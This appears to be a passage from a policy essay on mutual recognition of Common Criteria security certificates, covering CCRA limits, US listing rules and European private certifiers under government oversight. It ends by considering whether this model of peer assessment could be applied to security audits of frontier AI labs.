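Perhaps the assessors found weak schemes, and the members chose to lower the limit for everyone rather than embarrass individual governments by removing their schemes. We can't rule this out because the reports are confidential.

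It seems more likely that the assessments did not test whether different schemes would reach the same verdict on the same product. Assessors can establish that the German and Canadian certifiers each follow their procedures, but this does not show that the two would agree about the same firewall. Testing that would require members to give both schemes the same product and compare the results, which peer assessment does not involve. The Committee's emphasis on repeatable and comparable results fits this explanation well.

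Some of the same governments accepted each other's certificates at much higher assurance levels within a smaller group. Under the European agreement, BSI recognizes certain Common Criteria certificates from before April 2010 up to EAL7. This recognition was among a few neighbours who had worked together since the 1990s, and their trust probably owed more to that cooperation than to periodic visits. Product type also matters, since smartcards are a European speciality.

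The cut is also in tension with the drafters' original argument for peer assessment, that members must trust each other's judgement because written criteria cannot cover everything. By 2014 the members had decided to write down more of the tests and to recognize less of the work that depends on judgement.

### The exception for classified information

Even within these limits, a member may refuse a certificate for some uses. Article 3 of the Common Criteria text of 2000 already allowed a member to decline recognition that would conflict with national, international or European law. In particular, a member may decline when considering a product to protect information with a security classification or equivalent marking.

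The refusal applies "in respect of that application only". Canada could reject the German firewall for a network that carries military secrets but would still be expected to recognize its certificate when another agency wanted the firewall for an ordinary office. Unlike a refusal under Article 11, this one does not require Canada to dispute the quality of the German certifier's work.

The exception could be broad, because each government decides what it classifies. But it is weak evidence that peer assessment has failed, because the members wrote it into the Arrangement before they had carried out any periodic assessments under it. Few governments would let even a competent foreign official decide how they protect their secrets.

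The preamble expressly permits governments to make separate agreements if they want to rely on each other for such systems. The exception therefore leaves the buyers with the most to lose free to ignore the Arrangement, so their purchases are weak evidence of how much trust it has produced.

### What American buyers ask for

The United States has detailed public rules on what a certified product needs before it may protect a national security system (broadly, one that handles classified information or serves military or intelligence purposes). A federal policy, CNSS Policy 11, requires commercial security products for these systems to comply with NIAP's own programme. In *US NIAP Overview*, NIAP's director, Rolf (2025), calls NIAP the policy's enforcement mechanism.

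In practice, the product has to be on NIAP's Product Compliant List, which is separate from the international list on the Common Criteria portal. NIAP used to post products that other members had certified, but had stopped by January 2009 because the portal already listed them.

NIAP, the American scheme, can still list a product that was certified abroad. *Scheme Note 21* (2019), from the Swedish certifier CSEC, explains the process to vendors. CSEC notifies NIAP before the certification starts and names the product, the vendor and the NIAP-approved profile. After certification, the vendor or another interested party sends NIAP the certificate, the certification report, the security target, the administrators' guidance and a report on the tests that the profile requires. CSEC does not review the test report, because it has no authority to decide which products NIAP lists.

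NIAP may then carry out its own review. If it wants changes, the laboratory may have to redo part of the evaluation and CSEC may have to make a new certification decision, for which it can charge a fee. CSEC warns that its certificate "does not automatically mean" that NIAP will accept the product. Other members have accepted CSEC as a competent certifier, but NIAP does not rely on CSEC's certificate alone for these purchases.

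NIAP's listing rules also go beyond what the Arrangement requires:

- **Exact conformance:** According to atsec, a product must match a NIAP-approved profile exactly, and the profile must cover the main purpose for which the vendor markets the product. An EAL2 certificate without a profile would not qualify, although every member recognizes it.
- **Known vulnerabilities:** atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation* describes a NIAP policy from May 2025 that sets out which vulnerabilities keep a product off the list and which search terms laboratories must use to look for them.

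The vulnerability rule is a sensible response to Janovsky and colleagues' finding that some certified products had flaws that were publicly known before certification. It makes the search for flaws depend less on how hard a particular laboratory chooses to look.

The NSA sets further requirements for commercial products used to protect classified information in a layered solution, where two independent products guard the same data. According to the NSA's *CSfC Components List*, which has entries up to June 2026, a product must first be on NIAP's list, whether an American or a foreign laboratory tested it. For some technologies, the evaluation must also cover security features that NIAP treats as optional. The NSA then considers the vendor's record of fixing vulnerabilities, its supply chain and any foreign ownership or influence. The vendor must also sign an agreement to fix vulnerabilities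 promptly.

The table shows what these rules would mean for our German firewall, certified at EAL2 without a cPP.

| Buyer | Is the certificate enough? | What else the buyer may need |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian agency, ordinary office network | Yes, under the Arrangement | Nothing, though the agency need not buy |
| Canadian agency, classified network | Canada may decline to recognize it | National approval or a separate agreement |
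| American agency, national security system | No | Conformance to a NIAP-approved profile and a place on NIAP's list |
| American agency, layered solution for classified data | No | All of the above, plus any extra features, the NSA's approval and an agreement with the vendor |

Most of these rules apply equally to products that NIAP has certified itself, so they are weak evidence that the United States distrusts foreign certifiers. The NSA wants to know about a vendor's supply chain and how it fixes flaws, and a Common Criteria certificate at EAL2 provides little information about either. NIAP's right to review a foreign evaluation again before listing the product is better evidence of distrust, or at least of caution.

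NIAP's own process for evaluating and certifying commercial products has also drawn criticism. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) raised concerns about it while auditing how the US military handled vulnerabilities in two products from the software company Ivanti. It recommended corrections and published a redacted version of its advisory. Other members could therefore learn about problems at an issuing scheme from that country's own auditors, while any similar finding by peer assessors would have stayed in the committees.

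### Certificates that go beyond recognition

Buyers can also rely on parts of a certificate that their governments have not agreed to recognize. On 29 June 2024, the CCRA list had 37 active certificates in the product group that includes firewalls. Of these, 26 were for EAL3 or higher, which is above the limit for recognition without a cPP.

Vendors that cared only about recognition under the Arrangement would have little reason to pay for evaluation at levels higher than it covers. Some presumably sell to governments that ask for higher levels or recognize them under the European agreement, and others may hope to impress private customers. Their customers seem to value evaluations that the Arrangement does not require members to recognize.

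Fortinet, one of the vendors on the list, obtained two certificates for the same version of its software. The Canadian scheme certified its firewalls with FortiOS 6.2.7 at EAL4 in October 2021, and certified FortiOS 6.2.7 against a profile three months later. Some customers probably wanted a level and others a profile. The two evaluations may have shared much of their evidence, but they still fall short of the members' aim of evaluating a product once.

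### What vendors say about recognition

*How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2021 survey of organizations about the Common Criteria. Of the product makers who answered the question on mutual recognition, 45.9% agreed that it was lacking among the countries where they sold their products.

Only about 60 product makers answered, so even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 58%. The researchers instead recruited people through the Common Criteria conference, a users' forum, research papers, the list of certified products and partners of the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Of the organizations in the whole survey, 61% operated in Australia, and product makers elsewhere may well have had different experiences.

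The question also covers more than the Arrangement's members. It is about the countries where a vendor sells, which could include China, a non-member with its own version of the standard. One vendor complained that testing under FIPS 140-3, a standard for cryptographic modules, did not count towards a Common Criteria evaluation. The complaint is fair, but it concerns recognition between standards rather than between governments.

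Another respondent pointed out that certificates last two years in the American scheme and five in Canada's. This difference probably still matters, because the NSA's list includes a storage product certified on 24 April 2024 whose certificate needed an extension exactly two years later. NIAP has since changed its policy on certificate length, according to a May 2026 newsletter from Corsec, so the difference may be shrinking.

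The survey is therefore better evidence that vendors find the system fragmented than that governments refuse each other's certificates. Recognition was also not the most common complaint. About 61% of respondents thought evaluations took too long compared with a product's life, and 54% thought they cost too much for the benefit.

### The case for a narrow promise

Defenders of the 2014 text can argue that narrowing recognition made it more dependable. A promise to accept any EAL4 certificate was of little use if officials privately doubted some schemes. An EAL2 evaluation, or one against a detailed profile, leaves less room for disagreement, so a government can accept the result without worrying much about who supervised it. NIAP still tells vendors that "in many cases" they can have a product evaluated once and sell it globally.

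The growth in membership gives this view some support. The BSI lists 25 countries that had signed by September 2014, and there are now at least 36 members, so the lower limit evidently did not make the Arrangement unattractive. But most of the newcomers only accept certificates and do not issue them, which commits them to very little.

A stricter test is whether a product evaluated against a shared profile can enter another member's market without a second review. Under the Arrangement, a product for an ordinary Canadian office needs no further review. NIAP may still review products for American national security systems, even when the vendor has used the exact profile that NIAP approved. Much of this extra review probably falls within the exception for classified information, so it does not mean that the United States has broken its commitment.

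The defenders are probably right about ordinary government purchases, where a narrow promise that members keep is more useful to a vendor than a broad one they might break. But this is only modest support for peer assessment, since recognition became easier to honour after 2014 largely because members had to trust each other's judgement less.

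## Commercial certifiers and the need for government oversight

The 2014 text of the Arrangement limits who may issue a certificate as well as how much of a certificate other members recognize. A member may not have several certifiers, and a certifier may not be purely commercial, so Canada, for example, relies on a single German authority when it recognizes a German certificate. The European Union's scheme, the EUCC, allows both multiple certifiers and purely commercial ones. Seven of the eighteen issuing members belong to the Union, so the Management Committee had to determine what government involvement adds to a certificate that a company cannot provide.

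### Why members wanted only governments

The Committee first adopted the rule in 2006. In the CCRA's record of the decision, it admitted that some clauses of the Arrangement would permit several certifiers or commercial ones. It based the ban on other passages, which in its view rely on government organizations to build trust in each other's judgement through "open discussion and debate". Because only governments sit on the Arrangement's committees, a company that issued certificates would not take part in members' discussions of hard cases, and the other members would have to trust the judgement of people they seldom met.

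The Committee therefore required trust between governments "in addition to compliance with certain standards", so a company could meet every standard and still not qualify. France and Germany kept this principle when they agreed to recognize each other's faster, fixed-time certifications. Their agreement, which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI has published, also excludes multiple and purely commercial certifiers.

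The Committee's practical doubts about companies, such as whether they could stay impartial and afford proper oversight, are weaker grounds for a ban because governments can have the same problems. Singapore's first agency, for example, could not fund its work.

### What accreditation already covers

A company can also have its competence and impartiality tested outside the CCRA, through accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065. This accreditation covers how a certifier is organized, how it stays independent and whether its staff are qualified, and CCRA assessors may rely on it for most of their checklist. A government check on an accredited company therefore looks redundant.

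Accreditation can also involve more than reviewing documents. Combitech (2026), a Swedish company that tests and certifies products, tells clients that they must let assessors from Swedac, Sweden's accreditation body, watch its certifiers at work on the clients' premises. According to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, a December 2024 amendment to the Union's own scheme added a guidance document on accrediting Common Criteria certifiers, so accreditation bodies do not have to rely on the general standard alone.

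ISO/IEC 17065 applies to certifiers of almost anything. An accreditation assessor can confirm that a certifier has a procedure for reviewing laboratory reports, but may not be able to tell whether it was right to accept a vendor's excuse about a malformed packet. CCRA assessors are experienced certifiers who have dealt with such excuses. *CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), a guide to the new rules by the Swedish certifier CSEC, identifies the check on technical competence as the main difference between the CCRA and the EUCC. A scheme that wants to join the CCRA must show its competence on at least two real certifications, which foreign experts discuss with its staff on site. The EUCC has no such requirement.

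This is a good argument for assessment by technical peers, but not for requiring that those peers work for governments. An accreditation body could hire experienced certifiers and give them the same files. Accreditation therefore addresses most of the Committee's practical doubts, and could in principle also address the one about technical competence. But it does not provide a government that the other members know and can hold to account.

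### Private certifiers in the European scheme

EUCC certificates have two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ in how thoroughly the laboratory tests whether an attacker could exploit weaknesses in the product. This is called the AVA_VAN level in the regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025). Certifiers need accreditation to work at either level, and those working at "high" also need authorization from the national cybersecurity certification authority. The EUCC has its own peer assessment, but according to personal notes by k-candidate (2025), it covers only certifiers that issue "high" certificates, so a company that works only at "substantial" might never be assessed by anyone from another country.

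ENISA announced the first EUCC certificates, from France, in April 2025. In July the testing company DEKRA issued the first certificate at the "substantial" level, for a cryptographic software library for satellite navigation. According to ENISA's *First EUCC Certificate at level substantial* (2025), Spain's accreditation body had accredited DEKRA as both a laboratory and a certifier. The Spanish authority endorsed this and supervises the certificate.

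Combitech also has both roles, so a vendor can pay one company to test its product and to check the test. Combitech requires its laboratory and its certification centre to be strictly independent of each other, and it documents an impartiality declaration for everyone who works on a product. Every 18 months it also asks interested parties, by email or web form, whether they consider it impartial. It lists these parties as CSEC, its customers and Combitech itself. Customers benefit from a lenient certifier, so CSEC is the only listed party that is likely to object.

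This is close to what the Committee feared in 2006. Vendors also had reason to want governments to stay involved, because they needed recognition outside Europe. Eurosmart (2023), a digital security industry association, called international recognition "a significant uncertainty" and urged EU states to uphold the CCRA's rules until the EUCC had an equivalent agreement with other countries.

### How a private certifier obtains the CCRA mark

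The Management Committee responded on 19 March 2025 with a policy called "CCRA and EUCC Co-existence". A private company may certify the product, but a government body that is itself an authorizing member must approve each certificate before it can carry the CCRA mark. In Sweden this body is CSEC. Suppose the German company takes the next version of its firewall to Combitech and wants to sell it in Canada. According to CSEC, the process works as follows:

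1. **Licence:** Combitech needs a licence from CSEC, which it has to obtain only once. Accreditation is a precondition, but Combitech must also submit the certificate, the certification report and the laboratory's technical report from a pilot certification. CSEC uses them to judge its methods and technical competence.
2. **Application:** Combitech sends CSEC the draft security target for the firewall and the plan for the evaluation. CSEC decides whether the certification may continue under the CCRA.
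3. **Reporting:** When the evaluation is finished, CSEC receives all the technical reports, the certification report and a draft certificate, along with a statement that every open issue has been closed. It checks whether the work meets the CCRA's requirements.
4. **Decision:** If CSEC is satisfied, it approves the mark and publishes the certificate on the Common Criteria portal.

The early review lets CSEC object to a badly drawn scope before the laboratory has spent months on it. But CSEC may do the whole review at the end, or even after Combitech has issued the EUCC certificate, in which case Combitech reissues the certificate with the mark. A late review can still stop a poor certificate from being recognized, but if the laboratory should have tested something else, CSEC finds out only after the testing is done.

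If the review fails, the certificate may not carry the mark, and Combitech can appeal. The EUCC certificate stays valid, so the firewall would still be certified for buyers in the European Union, but Canada would not be committed to recognizing it.

This result is reasonable if CSEC refused because of a requirement that only the CCRA imposes. It is harder to defend if CSEC found that the laboratory had tested the firewall poorly, because the European certificate is based on the same tests. CSEC belongs to the authority that supervises EUCC certifiers in Sweden, so it could hardly ignore such a finding. But buyers might never hear of it, because an unmarked certificate looks the same whether CSEC refused the mark or the vendor never asked for it.

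The Committee had a precedent for this arrangement. ENISA notes that only public certifiers issued certificates under the older European agreement, except in one national scheme where a government approved certificates in advance. ENISA does not name the country, but it is evidently the Netherlands, where the private company TrustCB handles certifications under the national scheme. The ban on "purely" commercial certifiers evidently did not exclude a company that worked under a government in this way.

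In the study of smartcards by Janovsky and colleagues, Dutch products appeared to break the 18-month rule far less often than German, French or Spanish ones. Although this finding covers only one rule and one type of product, it is evidence against the view that companies are bound to be laxer than public certifiers.

### How peers would assess the overseer and the companies

A country that uses private certification companies still has to undergo peer assessment. CSEC expects the assessors to examine both the government overseer and the companies it has licensed. A periodic assessment may include a review of at least one certificate from each company, interviews with its certifiers and a visit to its premises. If a country has many such companies, the assessment team might recommend assessing only a sample of them. Sweden would hardly need sampling yet, since its only known private certification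 companies are Combitech and atsec, which Swedac has accredited at both EUCC levels.

| | Accreditation | Government oversight | Peer assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The national accreditation body | The authorizing member, such as CSEC | Certifiers from other members |
| What they examine | Organization, impartiality, procedures and staff | A pilot certification, then the reports behind each certificate that is to carry the mark | The overseer's work and a few of the companies' certifications |
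| When | Before the company may issue EUCC certificates, with later checks | Before licensing, then for every marked certificate | About every five years |
| If the result is bad | The company cannot certify under the EUCC | The certificate does not carry the mark | The country must make corrections or, at worst, loses its status as an issuer |

Government oversight should catch far more bad certificates than peer assessment. Suppose a company seeks the mark for twenty products and has handled two of them badly. If CSEC reads all twenty files and recognizes a bad file half the time, it has a 75% chance of catching at least one of the two. Peer assessors with the same skill who read one file at random have a 5% chance of catching one.

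The peers would therefore do better to check the overseer. They could ask CSEC how many applications it has refused or sent back with questions, and read those files first. An overseer that had approved a hundred certificates without objection would deserve a closer look, even if the one file in the sample was good.

The new system may also make it harder to find good assessors, who have to be experienced certifiers. If every issuing member did an equal share, the seven EU members would have to fill 14 of the 36 assessor places in each five-year cycle. Where private companies take over certification, the government's own staff will only review other people's certifications. This is similar work, since certifiers have always spent much of their time reading laboratory reports, but it will keep the staff in practice only if enough vendors ask for the mark.

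### What has happened since the policy

According to CSEC, the EU's national schemes could issue new certificates until 27 February 2026. Poland's certifier, NASK, obtained its accreditation for the EUCC on 9 February 2026. According to NASK's *Common Criteria Certification*, its national Common Criteria programme now applies only to certificates it has already issued. NASK is a state institute, so certification in the Union has not become entirely private. It is unclear whether another government body has to review NASK's EUCC certificates before they can carry the mark.

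Sweden also had to handle certifications that its state certifier could not finish in time. The rules of FMV, the agency that houses CSEC, let a vendor and its laboratory move an unfinished certification to another certifier if CSEC has already received at least one evaluation report and commented on the work. The new certifier must have a CCRA licence if the vendor wants the mark. The vendor does not have to start again, but the new certifier has to decide how far to trust a review it did not carry out.

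The CCRA does not seem to have revised its assessment procedures. In October 2025, CSEC wrote that the shadow certification procedure would have to change, especially because one country may now have several commercial certifiers. It added that work on comparing both procedures with ISO/IEC 17065 was still in progress, and it continued to cite the old versions. The Common Criteria portal had announced no revision by the end of December 2025 and still listed the 2020 shadow certification procedure in October 2026. Until new versions appear, an assessment team visiting Sweden has no published rule on how many companies to examine.

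In March 2026 a page on the Common Criteria portal still directed countries that want to issue certificates to the 2006 decision against multiple and commercial certifiers. That ban is compatible with the new policy if the government body counts as the country's one certifier under the Arrangement and the companies count as its licensees. But an EU country applying to issue certificates would find only the ban on that page, even if all its certifiers are private.

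The number of EUCC certificates that carry the CCRA mark is unknown. The Dutch authority has authorized TrustCB to seek CCRA recognition for its EUCC certificates whenever a developer asks, so developers can request recognition in at least one country besides Sweden. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) lists six certificates issued between August 2025 and January 2026, but does not show which carry the mark. The Committee could easily publish a count, since every marked certificate is supposed to appear on the portal.

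The six certificates suggest that demand may be uneven. Four are for NXP chip products evaluated at EAL4 or EAL5, and the other two are for Cisco and Huawei products evaluated at EAL2. Under the CCRA's rules, other members would treat the NXP certificates as EAL2 unless they are based on a cPP. The mark is therefore worth more to Cisco and Huawei, because other members would recognize their whole evaluation.

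### Does the overseer have to be a government?

The 2025 policy accepts that a commercial body can certify well enough for other governments, but it still holds a government responsible for the result. Combitech has no seat on the Management Committee and no obligations to Canada under the Arrangement. If it became careless, Canada could raise the matter with Sweden in the Committee, and Sweden would risk its status as an issuer.

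Under this kind of accountability, the vendor pays CSEC a fee on top of what it pays Combitech, and CSEC needs staff who can follow a technical report closely enough to disagree with it. Private certifiers in some countries may be unable to get the mark at all. Greece, for example, is only a consuming member, so it has no authority of its own that could approve a certificate. Belgium has been a consuming member since December 2024 and could apply to become an issuer only after the two-year wait.

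Governments also have commercial motives. CSEC's guide presents the mark partly as a way to help European organizations compete globally, and an agency with that aim may be reluctant to refuse it. An independent body of experienced certifiers, paid by all the members, might be stricter. But it could not negotiate for a country or bind that country to correct its mistakes, and no one has tried such a body under the Arrangement. The Dutch and Swedish systems support the more modest claim that private companies can do the certifying if a competent public authority reads their work and can refuse the mark.

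## Whether AI lab security audits have a common standard and a certifier to assess

AI labs, which develop the most capable AI models, also hire private firms to examine them, but apparently no public authority yet reads those firms' reports as CSEC reads Combitech's. An AI lab security audit is an outside examination of how well a developer protects its systems, secrets and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, so a theft from an American lab could harm people in Germany or Canada. The German and Canadian governments would like evidence that the lab is secure, but the American government is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors there.

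Under the CCRA's method, an American certifier would oversee the audits, and experts from Germany and Canada would assess the certifier. The argument for copying this method rests on six premises:

1. States share a standard and a method for auditing AI labs.
2. Each state has a competent certifier, with finished audits for the others to review.
3. A sound certifier yields sound audits, and checking it costs less than inspecting each lab directly.
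4. Foreign assessors can see enough to judge the certifier without learning dangerous secrets.
5. States report honestly and accept adverse findings.
6. Checks come fast enough and have consequences.

How states would treat each other's assessors matters only if those assessors have a standard to apply, a certifier with finished work to examine, and a good reason to examine the certifier instead of the lab.

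### Standards for protecting an AI lab

A useful standard tells an auditor how to test each requirement. Suppose a standard requires that only authorized staff can copy the model weights. One auditor might read the access policy and interview two administrators, while another might spend three weeks trying to steal the weights. Both could report that the lab meets the requirement, and a foreign government would have no way to compare their reports. The Common Criteria reduce this problem with a shared methodology and, for products such as firewalls, required evaluation activities.

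The best-known security scale for AI labs comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 ways to attack a lab and estimates which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, could use each one. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and recommends preliminary benchmarks for them.

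Unlike an EAL, a RAND level describes which attackers an AI lab could withstand. This is more useful to a foreign government but much harder to verify. The benchmarks list measures for a lab to take, without instructions for auditing them. A lab could also take every measure and still have its model weights stolen by the kind of attacker it had prepared for.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to the techniques and know-how behind a model. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes five more levels. RAND calls the framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so an auditor could not use these levels as a test either.

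The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts the US government's general catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, to the buildings and computers in which labs develop their models. NIST also publishes procedures for assessing these controls, so an auditor could start from those. But the first version of the standard has only 43 controls, and it concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because labs have to plan these years ahead. The standard is meant to let labs reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

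According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are helping to write the standard, including decision-makers at AI labs, national security leaders and chip providers. A similar mix of people wrote the firewall profile, but the CCRA had endorsed their group. Governments have no comparable arrangement for endorsing a standard for AI labs.

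The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more closely tied to law. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, its security part requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life and covers physical security and insiders as well as hacking. Each developer sets its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop, much as a vendor writes its own security target under the Common Criteria. Common Criteria laboratories share a method for checking that target, but the code has no equivalent for deciding whether protection is adequate. Developers may also choose not to follow the code and show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

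General security standards have a more developed audit practice. Hospitals, banks and AI labs can all use ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks whether the organization has identified its risks, chosen measures against them and followed its own rules. The organization decides what the audit covers and how much risk to accept, so a certificate does not show that an AI lab could stop a foreign intelligence service from getting its model weights.

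American companies often obtain a SOC 2 report, in which accountants examine whether a company's controls work. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an audit firm describes a new offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These tests cover the behaviour of agents that businesses use, not the developer's defences against theft.

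| Standard | Main content | Test method for auditors? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels for model weights (2024) | Five levels defined by the attacker, with preliminary benchmarks | No |
| RAND's levels for algorithmic insights (2026) | Five levels of protection for techniques and know-how | No |
| SL5 standard (2026) | 43 controls, mainly for facilities, hardware and staff | Partly, if auditors adapt NIST's procedures |
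| EU code of practice (2025) | A goal of adequate security, which each developer makes specific | No shared method |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Requirements for managing security risks | Yes, for management, but not for resistance to a given attacker |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | A company's controls and the behaviour of AI agents | Yes, but not for theft of weights |

The first premise is therefore false for now. States have several good descriptions of a secure lab, but no shared way to establish that a particular lab is secure.

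States could develop a method, though probably not quickly. The Common Criteria took nearly five years to reach version 2.0, even though the people drafting them had long experience with older criteria. At that pace, states starting in January 2027 would finish in late 2031. They might need less time because they could build on NIST's procedures, or more because they have so little experience auditing AI labs.

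Even a finished evaluation method would not guarantee comparable results. CCRA members had a method for EAL4 and still lowered the limit on mutual recognition to EAL2. A first standard for AI labs would work better if it covered a few requirements that leave little to judgement, such as who can copy the weights and how much data can leave the building in a day.

### Who audits AI labs, and who checks the auditors

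Much of the current activity in the United States follows from a voluntary accord that the president and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026. In it, each company promises to work with an "independent external auditor", who will assess whether the company's internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

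The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), but no deadline applies to the audits themselves. Each company writes its own minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls and has until 31 January 2027 to adopt them, so an auditor could be in place a month before there are any standards to audit against.

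These audits may not cover the theft of model weights. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord's controls as monitoring what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeping them from hacking into other systems. A lab could do all of this well and still store its weights carelessly.

The accord does not specify who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack an equivalent of a CCRA certifier's rules for licensing laboratories.

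From January 2028, Illinois will go further by requiring developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's new AI safety law. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), each developer must publish a safety framework that includes cybersecurity controls to protect unreleased model weights. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied. Since developers write their own frameworks, a developer that promises little may pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

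The law also regulates the auditors to some extent. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence in frontier AI safety (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law bars financial interests between auditor and developer (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026), though the developer still chooses the auditor. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive every report, and could become something like a certifier if they questioned thin reports and sent them back. But LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists the agency's tasks as running reporting systems, issuing guidance and preparing annual reports, and does not mention licensing auditors.

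Two other states have taken first steps toward overseeing AI auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California has enacted laws that create a register of AI auditors, bar unregistered firms from offering audits, and call for working groups to draft standards. Virginia has commissioned a study on how to license auditors. A register shows the public who is auditing, but it serves as a licence only if the state checks applicants' competence before registering them.

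Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, obtain access to their models and order recalls. It can therefore examine developers directly, but it does not certify audits by others.

Accreditation bodies check the companies that issue ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, which AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic hold. But that standard was not written for attacks by foreign intelligence services, and hardly anyone supervises the auditors who carry out audits designed for AI labs. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit AI evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests by the developers or by firms they select.

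Foreign assessors would also have little to review in place of the evaluations a CCRA applicant submits. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for more rigorous audits, found that most outside assessments of AI developers relied on public information and publicly available products. When assessors did see confidential information, the developer could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. The accord may produce some fuller audits in 2027, and the first compulsory ones in Illinois will follow in 2028.

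Even then, Illinois could not join an arrangement like the CCRA, which admits only representatives of national governments. The United States would have to name a national certifier for AI labs, as it named NIAP for Common Criteria products. Many foreign governments might be interested in such a body, since News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

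But most of those countries have no frontier AI lab, so a certifier there would have no audits to oversee. All six companies in the accord are American, and most other leading developers are Chinese, with a few elsewhere, such as Mistral in France. The second premise requires a competent certifier in each state, but certifiers become competent through practice, and those in only two or three states could get it. The other states could join only as the equivalent of consuming members.

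This would also leave very few assessors. The CCRA can draw experienced certifiers from seventeen other countries for each assessment. If only the United States, China and France had certifiers for AI labs, a team of two from different countries would always come from the two states not being assessed. Every state would therefore assess every other in every cycle, and rotating the assessors could no longer discourage states from trading favours.

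### A fixed product and a changing organization

If states had a common standard and certifiers for AI lab security, a favourable report on the American certifier would be evidence about the labs only if good oversight of certifiers reliably led to good audits. Nobody has shown how well checks on a certifier predict security, even for Common Criteria products. The inference is weaker still for AI labs because the labs keep changing.

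Our German firewall's certificate covers one fixed version, so if the BSI doubts a result, it can ask the laboratory to rerun the test. A second laboratory could buy another copy and repeat the test years later.

An AI lab, unlike a numbered version of a product, keeps changing after it is audited. In a single week it may hire engineers, connect a new data centre, give a contractor access to its code and start training another model. If the certifier later doubts an audit, the auditor cannot re-examine the lab as it was. The certifier therefore has to rely more heavily on the auditor's notes, and foreign assessors have to rely on the certifier's reading of them.

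Some of what an AI lab needs to protect exists outside its computers. RAND points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give away an important technique. An auditor can check that the lab trains its staff to be discreet, but cannot test what they will say in future conversations.

To estimate how quickly an audit could go out of date, suppose that each week there is a small, constant chance that a change at the AI lab makes the auditor's main conclusion false.

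| Chance per week | Still true after six months | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 88% | 77% | 27% |
| 2% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |

No one knows the real rate, and a good security team would notice and reverse some of the harmful changes. But even at the lower rate, five years, the time a Common Criteria certificate normally stays on the official list, would be far too long to rely on an audit of an AI lab.

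Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This gap matters most for tests of the models themselves. Security auditors may have an easier time, because the locks, access rights and background checks they examine change more slowly.

Audits of AI labs can still have value even though a lab is an organization rather than a product. Accreditation bodies routinely audit organizations, and CCRA assessors do the same when they visit a certifier. Auditors can account for change by examining how the lab approves changes and then sampling its decisions over a whole year. If the rule is that two managers must approve anyone's access to the weights, the auditor can pick fifty people with access and look for both approvals. If all fifty have both, the lab probably follows the rule most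 of the time, even though the list of people will be different next month.

Sampling works best for frequent, routine decisions. It works badly for rare exceptions that matter a great deal because a determined attacker needs only one of them. For example, an executive might tell the security team to open a connection over a weekend so that a training run can finish on time.

The scope of an audit is harder to define for an organization than for a product. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) describes a dispute over the scope of a safety audit, though not a security audit. OpenAI invited six evaluators from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, to work inside the company for four months. Apollo's head of research then complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterization.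 Under the Common Criteria, the vendor and the laboratory could have used the security target to settle the matter. A certifier for AI labs could require a similar document and publish it, which would prevent some of these disputes with little extra work.

Researchers would also find it hard to learn whether the oversight worked. Janovsky and colleagues used a public database of product flaws, but no such database exists for AI labs. A lab may not know that someone has copied its weights, or may know and not disclose it. A certifier that had approved poor audits for years could therefore look as good as a careful one.

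### A few AI labs instead of thousands of products

The CCRA relies on assessments of certifiers, which support only a weak inference about the products they certify, partly because repeating the product evaluations would be so expensive. At $200,000 each, repeating those behind every active certificate in Janovsky and colleagues' study would cost about $326 million, and a government that trusted no other certifier would have to pay this alone. Peer assessment takes only about one working day on site for every nine certificates in each five-year cycle.

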